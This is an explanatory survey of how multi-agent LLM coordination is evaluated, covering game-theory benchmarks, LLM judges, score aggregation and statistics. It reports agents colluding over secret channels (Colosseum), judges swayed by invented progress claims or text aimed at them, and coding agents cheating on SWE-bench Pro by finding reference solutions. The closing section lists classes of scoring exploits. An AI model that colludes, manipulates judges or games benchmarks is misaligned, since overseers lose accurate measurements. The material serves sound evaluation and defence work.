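Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied all three rules to language models in *GT-HarmBench*. They took risks from a public catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and had GPT-5.1 turn them into stories with the structure of six two-player games. In one story, two AI companies each decide whether to restrict the use of their models for political manipulation. The current version, from November 2026, has 1,535 scenarios, down from 2,009 in an earlier one.

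Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, advised each player separately, with no messages exchanged. The researchers then combined each model's two answers and checked whether they led to the best outcome. Judged by total payoff, they did in 61 per cent of cases. The table gives the average results for the worst-off rule, which gives a clear target in Chicken. The random and normalised figures are calculated from how many of the four possible outcomes are best.

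| Game | Scenarios | Best outcome for the worst-off | Random choice | Normalised | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 25% | 0.29 | 32% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 25% | 0.69 | 13% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 25% | 0.43 | 76% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | about 50% | about 0 | 49% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 25% | 1.00 | 100% |

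The models' raw score was 47 per cent in both the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, but random choices would reach the best outcome in a quarter of prisoner's dilemma games and about half of battle of the sexes games. The models therefore did no better than chance in the battle of the sexes. When copies of the same model played it together, each tended to choose the option it favoured. Pairing different models raised the success rate by 6 points in that game but lowered it by 6 points across all six games.

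In the stag hunt, the last column counts both equilibria, so pairs settled on the safe option in about 19 per cent of scenarios, and the two players chose different options in 24 per cent. The pure coordination score partly reflects models' habit of choosing the first option listed. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4o's score fell from 69 to 52 per cent, close to chance, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 90 to 87.

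Choosing among the three welfare rules made little difference. The product and worst-off rules gave identical averages in every game except Chicken, where they gave 74 and 77 per cent. Chicken is sensitive to the exact payoffs because two players who both back down might earn a total of 6, while a fighter and a player who yields earn 5. Raising the fighter's payoff by 2 makes the second total larger without changing what either player prefers. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs while keeping each player's preferences the same, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67 per cent of draws for Chicken and never in the other games. The models' overall scores fell by 8 points on average, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

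Scoring by equilibrium instead of welfare makes a much bigger difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98 per cent of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Averaged over the six games, Opus leads Grok by 87 to 50 per cent under the worst-off rule, but Grok leads by 73 to 59 per cent if the target is a Nash equilibrium. Neither ranking measures only skill, because the models were advising one side, and an adviser who recommends defection may serve that client well even if two such advisers leave both clients worse off.

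The wording also changed the results. When 14 of the models saw only a table of payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 50 per cent to about 3 per cent, while success at pure coordination rose by 18 points. Adding a line about a promise, contract, payment, penalty or mediator improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent. But each of these lines named the cooperative action, so some of the improvement may come from the models following a hint.

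## Reading the record of play automatically

A game's software can record that a team failed to open a gate, but not that one agent had promised to bring the key. Finding the promise requires reading the messages, and a long game can produce thousands of them. Researchers therefore build tools that combine ordinary code with an LLM judge. The code checks facts, and the judge, a language model, reads the record of play and assigns labels or scores.

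### From log to report

Suppose agents A and B earn 10 points if they open a gate together by step 20. A has the key. At step 12, A tells B, "I'll bring the key to the north gate by step 20." B reaches the gate at step 15 and waits. At step 17, A writes in its private notes that there is ore nearby and the key can wait. At step 20, A is at the mine and the gate is still shut. The table shows how a scoring tool processes this exchange.

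| Stage | What happens | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Structured log | the game saves every message, note and action with its step and sender, plus the random seed | A's promise, A's note and both agents' moves |
| Replay | code reruns the game from the seed and the logged actions | the states match the log |
| Exact checks | code works out facts from the game state | A had the key, was six steps from the gate at step 12 and had a clear path |
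| Event detection | code or a small model picks out passages to examine | a message with a deadline, and no matching action |
| LLM judge | a model reads the passage in context and labels it | A made a promise, B did not release A from it, and A gave no warning |
| Human audit | people label a sample without seeing the judge's labels | the reader also finds a broken promise |
| Report | the tool gives counts, costs and links to the evidence | one promise, broken; 10 points missed; B waited five steps |

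The replay uses the logged actions because the models might choose differently if they were run again. It also reveals gaps in the log, which could make an honest agent look as if it had broken a promise.

Code should settle everything it can. It can work out from the game record where A was and whether A could have arrived in time, while a judge that has to infer these facts from a transcript may get them wrong. The judge should interpret the words. For example, "I could bring the key" is an offer rather than a promise, so A would have broken no promise if B had told it to fetch the ore instead. If A had blamed a blocked path, the judge could recognise the excuse, but code could check the replay to see whether it was true. Detecting events often requires a model too, since a search for "I'll" would miss "key's on its way".

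Designers can automate more of the reading by restricting what agents say. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents play games with fully specified payoffs, publicly announcing a move before choosing one. The software lists every combination of announcements and every opportunity to break one, so it can detect when an agent breaks its announcement without a judge. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, also recorded a private plan before each announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the breaks were already in the private plan, so those agents had not changed their minds after announcing. But some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. Code can show that an action did not match an announcement, but whether that is a broken promise depends on what the agents took the announcement to mean.

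### MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) relied much more heavily on judges. Teams of language models did six kinds of task: writing research proposals, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, programming, bargaining, and playing Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date.

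Each task has a set of milestones. A language model watches the run, decides which milestones the team has reached and notes which agents contributed. With *N* agents and *M* milestones, and with *nⱼ* as the number of milestones to which agent *j* contributed, the progress score is

KPI = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n_N*) / (*N* × *M*)

This formula penalises teams for dividing the work. If five agents reach ten milestones by handling two each, they score 10/50 = 0.2, but if every agent contributes to every milestone, they score 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they enlarged teams from one agent to seven, and attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating. The formula could produce such a fall even if the larger teams worked perfectly.

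A judge also marks each team out of five for communication and for planning. It gives zero for communication if the agents sent no messages. Zhu and colleagues average the two marks and multiply by 20 to get a coordination score out of 100. They score the task result separately, using a judge for research and bargaining and fixed rules for the other four tasks.

The coordination score was a poor predictor of the task score. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score, 75, and the lowest task score, 0.21 out of 100. In programming, the ranking of the five models by coordination was the exact reverse of their ranking by task score. Zhu and colleagues still call the coordination score a good indicator, saying that one model led on both measures in three of the six tasks, but their figures show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. They suggest that good coordination cannot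 make up for a lack of skill. That may be right, but the judge may also have rewarded messages that merely sounded organised.

There is little evidence that the marks are accurate. Six people marked 60 Werewolf runs, with two people marking each run, but nobody checked the other five tasks this way. Their average marks for each model were mostly close to the judge's. The paper reports that the largest difference in communication marks was 0.38, but its figures show 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, which people ranked third of five and the judge ranked joint last. Averages can also hide disagreement about individual runs, because marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low.

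### Cohen's kappa

A stricter check compares labels record by record. Suppose a person and a judge each read 100 records and look for a broken promise.

| | Judge: broken promise | Judge: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: broken promise** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Person: none** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 records, which sounds good. But both of them find nothing in most records, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

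κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. In this example, *pₑ* = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A judge that never reported a broken promise would also agree with the person on 90 records, but its kappa would be 0.

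In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges labelled the causes of failure in 360 runs. They agreed 80 per cent of the time on whether a team had reasoned wrongly from the evidence, but kappa was only 0.17. Two people also labelled 12 of the runs, and neither attributed any failure to hallucination (a made-up claim). Kappa is undefined for that label because the expected agreement is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. An audit therefore needs enough examples of each type of failure, including the rare ones.

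### MAST and the limits of human labels

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri et al., 2025) has labels for 14 ways that teams of language models fail, in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The labels include ignoring a teammate's input and failing to ask for clarification when it is needed.

Six experts built the list from records of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks. They compared their labels and revised the definitions over several rounds, and reached a high kappa of 0.88. Newcomers might agree less, because they wouldn't have worked out the definitions together. Cemri and colleagues then had an LLM judge apply the labels. With worked examples in its prompt, it matched the experts' labels 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

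A taxonomy built on one kind of team may not suit another. MAST came from systems whose agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private, and finds that labels such as "loss of conversation history" don't apply when each agent holds its own context. Some failures in these teams, such as never discovering what another agent can do, have no equivalent in MAST.

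People often disagree about why a team failed, yet researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they test a judge. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently sorted 536 failures into categories, and all three chose the same set of categories for only 52 per cent of them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Their first-round agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the cases until they were unanimous, so the final labels look more certain than their initial judgements were.

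A judge can agree with the majority vote of a group of experts more than the experts agree with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented facts in long transcripts. Agreement among the experts was 0.398 on a version of kappa for more than two people, while kappa between the judge and their majority vote was 0.707. One expert may be stricter than another, and a vote evens this out, so comparing a judge with a single person can make the judge look worse than it is.

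### Messages and actions in Colosseum

Even a judge that reads messages perfectly can't tell from them what agents went on to do. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026) measured messages and actions separately. In one of its games, six agents divide the jobs in a software project to earn a joint reward. The researchers gave two agents a secret channel and looked for signs of collusion, in which some agents work together at the expense of the group's goal.

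From the actions, the software calculates regret for each agent *i* instead of for the whole team, using that agent's reward *rᵢ* and holding everyone else's choices fixed:

*δᵢ* = max *rᵢ*(any choice by *i*, others' actual choices) − *rᵢ*(actual choices)

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the pair. If the pair could have earned 1 and 3 more points, their average regret is 2. If the other four could have earned 4, 5, 5 and 6 more, their average is 5, so the pair's advantage is 3. GPT-4o-mini also rates the messages for how strongly the agents seem to be colluding, and the researchers average its ratings over three versions of the prompt.

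The table shows what happened when they added the secret channel without telling the pair to collude.

| Models playing | Judge saw more collusion | Payoffs favoured the pair | Researchers' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini | yes | yes | direct collusion |
| Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking | yes | no | attempted collusion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini | no | yes | hidden collusion |

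The two measures disagreed for four of the six models. The Kimi agents discussed colluding but often chose actions that did not help them, so judging by messages alone would have overstated the effect of their plans. Kimi K2 Instruct's pair gained little even when it chose first, so the order of play does not explain its failure. The judge found little sign of collusion between the GPT-4.1-mini agents, but the pair's advantage was 18.5 per cent above the baseline.

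"Hidden collusion" may be too strong a term, however. A private channel also helps two agents avoid choosing the same job, so they could do better than the others without plotting against them, and payoffs alone don't show why they gained. The judge was a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have detected more in the messages.

### What misleads a judge

A capable judge can still give a misleading result if its prompt tells it to count the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The prompt told the judge to flag any statement that conflicted with the facts, so the judge counted an agent that pointed out the booking agent's mistake as having made it. In a later version of the experiment,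 the judge flagged 29 per cent of the facts it checked when agents worked separately and 55 per cent when every agent saw the others' output, which made the error seem to spread.

Rodrigues had three new judges separate what an agent asserted from what it reported as someone else's claim. When both counted, sharing output raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. When only assertions counted, the rate fell by 2 points with sharing, a change not distinguishable from zero. In 49 of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong city, the teammate attributed it to someone else. People have not yet checked the new labels, and later trials gave mixed results. One of twelve combinations of Claude judge and prompt found an increase in asserted errors, so the result still depends partly on the wording.

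Judges also tend to believe an agent's own account of what it did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 records of agents using websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but not their actions or the screens. More confident wording typically led judges to pass an extra 5 to 10 per cent of the failed runs. Claims of progress that had not happened raised the figure by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges. In one case, an agent clicked 31 March instead of 30 March. When the researchers rewrote its reasoning to say it had chosen the right date, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success. The judges date from 2025 or earlier and the runs did not involve teams, but agents that write to one another produce even more text that could mislead a judge.

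Text aimed at the judge, such as a line stating that the agent followed all its instructions, can be used to attack the scoring software. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may also prefer a longer record even when the extra steps add nothing, and may overlook a wrong value in an otherwise correct action. In the gate example, a judge could miss that A took the key to the south gate.

A judge may also do well on a benchmark without understanding the failures in it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 records in which researchers had inserted an error at one step. In 310 of them, that step was the last one with any written reasoning from the agent. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole record, was right 58.8 per cent. Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per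 cent, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

The choice of metric can hide the same problem. In another benchmark, judges had to name all the agents at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent, and blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent. When only the exact set of agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent and blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent.

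### Remedies and their limits

Judges are more reliable when the question is narrow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with people on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific matters, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. Complicated sets of labels also make judging less reliable. In *BenchTrace* (2026), kappa between two LLM annotators ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, and was lowest on two tasks with more complex lists of failures. A tool can therefore give the judge one short passage, the relevant facts from the replay and a single question, though the passage may leave out an earlier message that changes its meaning.

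Designers can also warn the judge not to trust what agents write about themselves. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the agents' reasoning prevents this manipulation, but judges then recognised fewer real successes, up to 13 points fewer for o4-mini. In a coordination game, a designer can hide private notes from the judge but not messages, because the judge has to assess those. The best protection is to check every claim in the messages against the game state.

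Using several judges shows whether a result depends on one model. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used three judges to mark models' explanations of failures, and the models' rankings stayed much the same across judges. But judges can all make the same mistake. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong fact, all three new judges reproduced the misleading increase.

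A designer can test for shared mistakes by damaging good records in known ways, as *BabelJudge* does. For example, if A delivers the key on time, the designer could move the delivery to step 25, after the deadline, and leave A's cheerful messages unchanged. A judge that still reports a kept promise is not checking the actions. Xu and Gao found that artificial errors can contain traces that reveal they are artificial, so the test also needs failures that agents produced on their own.

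People should also read some of the records the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 records for broken promises. If people check only those 20, they can find false alarms but not missed cases. If they also read 100 of the other 980 at random and find two with broken promises, the judge has probably missed about 20 in all, as many as it flagged. An estimate based on two cases is rough, and a larger sample would make it more precise.

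## Combining results across games and partners

A score in a coordination game belongs to a team, so a benchmark with several agents produces a table of scores, with a row for each agent under test and a column for each partner. Suppose agents A, B and C each play with a copy of themselves and with one another.

| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| **B** | 60 | 60 | 40 |
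| **C** | 20 | 40 | 90 |

On a plain average of each row, A comes first with 56.7 points, ahead of B with 53.3 and C with 50. If the designer leaves out play with copies, B leads with 50, followed by A with 40 and C with 30. If someone enters a fourth agent that behaves exactly like C, then C leads A and B on the average over all four partners, with 60 points to B's 50 and A's 47.5, even though A, B and C play the same way in all three cases.

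The Hanabi results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* show the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 17.0 points with bots trained on human games and 12.1 with the scripted bot. If both kinds of partner count equally, Astra leads off-belief learning by 14.6 to 12.4. If four in five partners are bots trained on human games, off-belief learning leads by 16.8 to 16.0. Astra's averages could be off by about 3 points, so the exact mix of partners at which the lead changes is uncertain.

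Full tables also grow quickly. *The Convention Gap* (2026) crosses seven Hanabi agents, which makes 49 ordered pairings at 100 games each.

### Why Elo fits team games poorly

Many benchmarks replace such a table with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating *r*, and the predicted chance that *i* beats *j* is

*Pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*)/400))

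After each game, *i*'s rating changes by *K*(*S* − *Pᵢⱼ*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo is still widely used, including for language models.

Elo ratings are calculated from match results, but partners in a coordination game don't beat each other, so a designer first has to define what counts as a win. The designer can credit a win to whichever agent scores higher with the same partner. In games between teams, the designer can instead credit the team's win to every member, but this mixes an agent's skill with its teammates' skill and the luck of its role. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem in Werewolf by estimating a separate contribution for each role from 31,472 games.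 It still lists how to convert team results into ratings for individual models as an open question.

A deeper problem is that a single rating per agent leaves out which partners the agent works well with. Suppose A and B share one convention, C and D share another, and pairs score 90 if their conventions match and 10 if they don't. Each agent then averages 36.7 with the other three. Any method that gives each agent a single rating will rate all four equally and predict the same score for every pair, even though each pair scores either 90 or 10.

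Elo has the same weakness in contests. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. All three get a rating of 0, so Elo predicts an even chance in every match. Adding a copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to +63, because A now faces two agents that beat it and B faces two that it beats.

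### Other ways to combine the table

The next table shows the results of several alternatives on the first example, before and after the copy of C joins. The copy always gets the same result as C.

| Method | A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.7, 53.3, 50 | 47.5, 50, 60 |
| Average over fixed groups | 47.5, 50, 60 | 47.5, 50, 60 |
| Worst partner | 20, 40, 20 | 20, 40, 20 |
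| Nash averaging | 52.9, 52.9, 52.9 | 52.9, 52.9, 52.9 |
| Copeland voting | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 1, 2, 1.5 |

**Fixed groups.** The designer sorts partners into groups before the test, averages within each group, and then averages the groups. Here A and B form one group and C the other. Adding a copy of C changes nothing, because the copy joins C's group. But the result depends heavily on the choice of groups, and C wins here only because its group counts for half. This method suits a designer who knows roughly which partners an agent will meet.

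**Worst-partner scoring** gives each agent its lowest average with any partner. B wins because it never averages below 40. This method suits uses where one failed partnership does serious harm, but a single very weak partner can determine every agent's score. In *The Convention Gap*, games with Flawed, one of the seven agents, end early, so worst-partner scores there would probably reflect little besides play with Flawed.

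**Nash averaging.** Balduzzi and colleagues treat the table as a contest between two imaginary players. One chooses a mix of agents to make the score as high as possible, and the other chooses a mix of partners to make it as low as possible. The method has three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of this contest.
2. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Score each agent by its average over the equilibrium mix of partners.

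In the example, the weights are 4/17 on A, 7/17 on B and 6/17 on C, and every agent averages 900/17, or about 52.9. When the copy of C is added, C and its copy get 3/17 each and the scores stay the same.

Nash averaging also protects against duplicated games. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task, on which C scores highest, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88 and reverses the ranking. Nash averaging on the original three tasks gives A and C 85.06 each and B 85.00, and adding an exact copy of the third task would not change those scores. But it gives the second task no weight, even though the gap between A and C is larger there than on any task except the third.

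Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found that Nash averaging can discard most of a benchmark. When they applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, only four games had any weight. Adding a random player and human scores produced a different set of four, with one game in common. The method also needs scores on a common scale, such as the normalised scores described earlier. Earlier extensions of Nash averaging to games with many players and mixed interests did not guarantee protection against copies, but the method in *Deviation Ratings* (2025) does.

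**Voting.** Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, so scores from different games need no common scale. In a coordination game, each partner can be a voter. They compare several rules:

- **Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for each rival that it beats on a majority of votes, and half a point for a tie.
- **Ranked pairs** accepts these majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.
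- **Iterative maximal lotteries** finds a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average, puts those agents at the top, removes them and repeats.

Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries resist copied candidates, but Copeland's method does not. None of them resists copied voters, which Lanctot and colleagues chose so that designers can give some tasks more weight. In an agent-by-partner table, a new agent is both a candidate and a voter, so copying an agent also adds a vote. For example, A and B tie when C prefers B, another partner prefers A and the third is indifferent. If a copy of C joins, it also votes for B, and B beats A by two votes to one. A designer who wants protection from copies therefore has to fix the list of voting partners in advance.

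Voting ignores the size of differences, so a lead of 90 to 89 counts as much as one of 90 to 20. Voting methods can still predict results well. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal, to rank human players, then used the rankings to predict the order of finish in 3,000 other games. Copeland's method, which is a voting method, made fewer errors than Elo.

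No single method is right for every test. Publishing the whole table lets readers apply their own weights and see which partnerships fail.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest shows how much a ranking can change with the partners. In late 2024, it applied Melting Pot's idea of held-out partners to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model even then, so the contest compared the code that teams wrote around the model.

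The agents played five text-based games in which interests partly coincide:

- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourites choose where to meet, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- **State Formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
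- **Reality Show:** contestants talk and then play small games such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

Teams could practise on public versions. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners and ranked them by Elo. The top five went on to a final, where they played with one another and with a baseline called the rational agent.

| Agent | Elo, first stage | Elo, final |
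|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The first-stage leader came last in the final, below the baseline, and the agent that had placed fourth won. Their first-stage ratings differed by only 24 Elo points, a lead that predicts winning 53 per cent of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the reversal, and the new partners may explain the rest.

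A different ranking rule would not have predicted the final result. In the first stage, in2ai_megamind ranked first or tied for first under Elo, Copeland's method, ranked pairs and iterative maximal lotteries, while the eventual winner ranked between second and eighth, depending on the method. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents led under every method, but their figures show this only for the final. Even there, the methods disagreed about in2ai_megamind, which the three voting rules ranked fourth of six and Elo ranked last.

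The average normalised score was 0.43, and only five agents did clearly better than the baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

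These labels are hard to separate from the games because, in the published descriptions, only Pub Coordination is labelled for coordination and only Reality Show for following conventions. A low score on either label could therefore reflect some other feature of that game. Several teams also reported much higher scores during practice than in the final test, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios.

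### How many episodes are enough

If an agent succeeds at a true rate *p* in *n* independent episodes, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

At a true rate of 50 per cent, this gives the following margins.

| Episodes per agent | One agent's rate | Difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 22 points | ± 31 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points | ± 14 points |
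| 400 | ± 5 points | ± 7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. The formula fails for rates near 0 or 100 per cent, and at exactly 0 or 100 it gives a margin of zero. The dining philosophers who talked for three rounds never deadlocked in 20 episodes, but a true deadlock rate of up to about 14 per cent would be consistent with that.

Small samples particularly distort the worst-partner score. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time with each of ten partners. With 20 episodes per partner, its lowest observed rate will average about 33 per cent by chance alone. With 400 episodes each, it will average about 46 per cent.

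### Pairings that share an agent

The formula also assumes that every result is independent, but A's games with B and with C both depend on A. If A has an odd habit, both scores drop. In the cross-play tests of *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, each model wrote six programs. Pairing every program with the other five, in both orders, gave 30 pairings of 1,024 games, or 30,720 games in all. One bad program would affect ten of the 30 pairings.

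For example, suppose each program adds its own fixed amount to the score of any team it joins, and these amounts have a standard deviation of *σ*. The average over all pairings then contains twice the average of the six amounts, so its standard error, the typical size of its error, is 2*σ*/√6 = 0.82*σ*. Treating the 30 pairings as independent would give √2*σ*/√30 = 0.26*σ*, less than a third of the correct figure. Repeated answers to the same question cause a similar error in ordinary tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases where the correct standard error is more than three times the usual one.

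Designers can account for these links with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results and recalculates the score. The samples have to keep linked results together:

1. **Agents.** For each model, draw as many programs or training runs as it had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the results of each one drawn, but leave out any pairing of a program with itself, because that would be self-play.
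2. **Games.** Draw whole games with replacement if the conclusion is meant to cover other games of the same kind. If it concerns only these games, keep them all.
3. **Seeds.** Within each game, draw the random seeds that set the maps or shuffles. If several pairings played the same seed, keep their results together.
4. **Scores.** Rebuild the table and recalculate everything, including the ranking.
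5. **Interval.** Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the interval, and the share of samples in which each agent comes first shows how secure the top place is.

Recent benchmarks for competitive games use parts of this procedure. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) draws whole matches, which keeps the players in each match together, and refits the Elo ratings each time. It draws within each of its ten games, so its intervals don't reflect how the ranking might change with other games. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues draw whole blocks of 100 hands, because the models' memory carries over from hand to hand within a block. They also play every set of deals twice with the seats swapped, which removes some of the luck of the cards.

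A bootstrap cannot make up for a small number of programs or games. With only six programs, its intervals are rough and often too narrow. Playing more games with the same six would leave the standard error in the example at 0.82*σ*, whereas spreading the same 30,720 games over 12 programs would reduce it to 0.58*σ*.

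## Attacking the scoring software

Combining scores makes sense only if agents earned them by playing the game. An exploit instead raises the reported score through a fault in the game's software or scoring code. For example, if a card game stores both hands in a file that either player can open, a pair can get a perfect score without giving a single hint. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such bugs from flaws in what the score rewards, though the two overlap. Bugs can be fixed in the software, but preventing legal strategies that score well without real coordination requires changing the rules.

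Designers can't count on agents not to exploit faults in scoring software. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, they confirmed cheating on 24 per cent of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5, then 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Agents often found the reference solution in the project's version history. The figures show that a fault which hardly affects one model's score can account for most of another's. They don't measure how inclined each model is to cheat, because the test settings differed between models.

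### Eight classes of fault

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews past incidents and sorts the underlying faults into eight classes. The table gives each class, a form it could take in a coordination game, and a repair. The middle column is inferred, because the benchmarks audited in the paper tested work such as programming and web browsing, not coordination.

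| Class of fault | Possible form in a coordination game | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | a player's program runs in the same process as its partner's and can read the partner's private observations | run each player and the scorer separately |
| Answers are within reach | hidden cards or the random seed sit in a file that players can open | keep them on the game's server and send each player only its own view |
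| The scorer runs agents' text as code | the game executes a move instead of just reading it | accept only moves in a fixed format |
| Text can steer an LLM judge | a message to a partner is really written for the judge | mark off agents' text and check it against the game state |
| Answer matching is too loose | when players must name the same city, a long list of cities counts as a match | require one answer and compare it exactly |
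| The scoring logic has gaps | crashed episodes drop out of the average, so crashing beats losing | count crashes as failures |
| The scorer trusts agents' output | a player reports its own delivery and the game awards the points | work out the result from the server's record |
| Agents have excessive permissions | players who may not talk can both write to a shared folder | give each player only the access the game needs |

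Some of these faults matter more when there are several agents. An empty shared folder reveals nothing in a test of one agent, but in a game without communication, two players could use it to agree on an answer, which would remove the whole difficulty. An audit designed for single agents might therefore rate the folder as harmless. Similarly, in a game of private information, the "answer" may be just what the partner can see.

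Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist of 30 questions. One item is to run an agent that gives empty responses and treat any score above zero as a sign of a fault. In a coordination game, an idle player can score above zero even when the scoring software works correctly, so the designer should first work out the idle player's expected score and then investigate anything higher.

### BenchJack

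Answering the checklist by hand takes time for every new benchmark, so Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages:

1. **Map the evaluator.** The agent finds the scoring code, the task files and every point where the scorer reads something that a tested agent could have changed.
2. **Scan for faults.** It checks the code against the eight classes, with help from conventional code-analysis tools, and records where each fault is and which tasks it affects.
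3. **Confirm the fault.** It tries to collect points without doing the tasks. It has to start the benchmark in the official way, and use only information and actions that a tested agent would have.

The third stage matters because a suspicious line of code may be harmless, but a high score for no work is hard to dispute.

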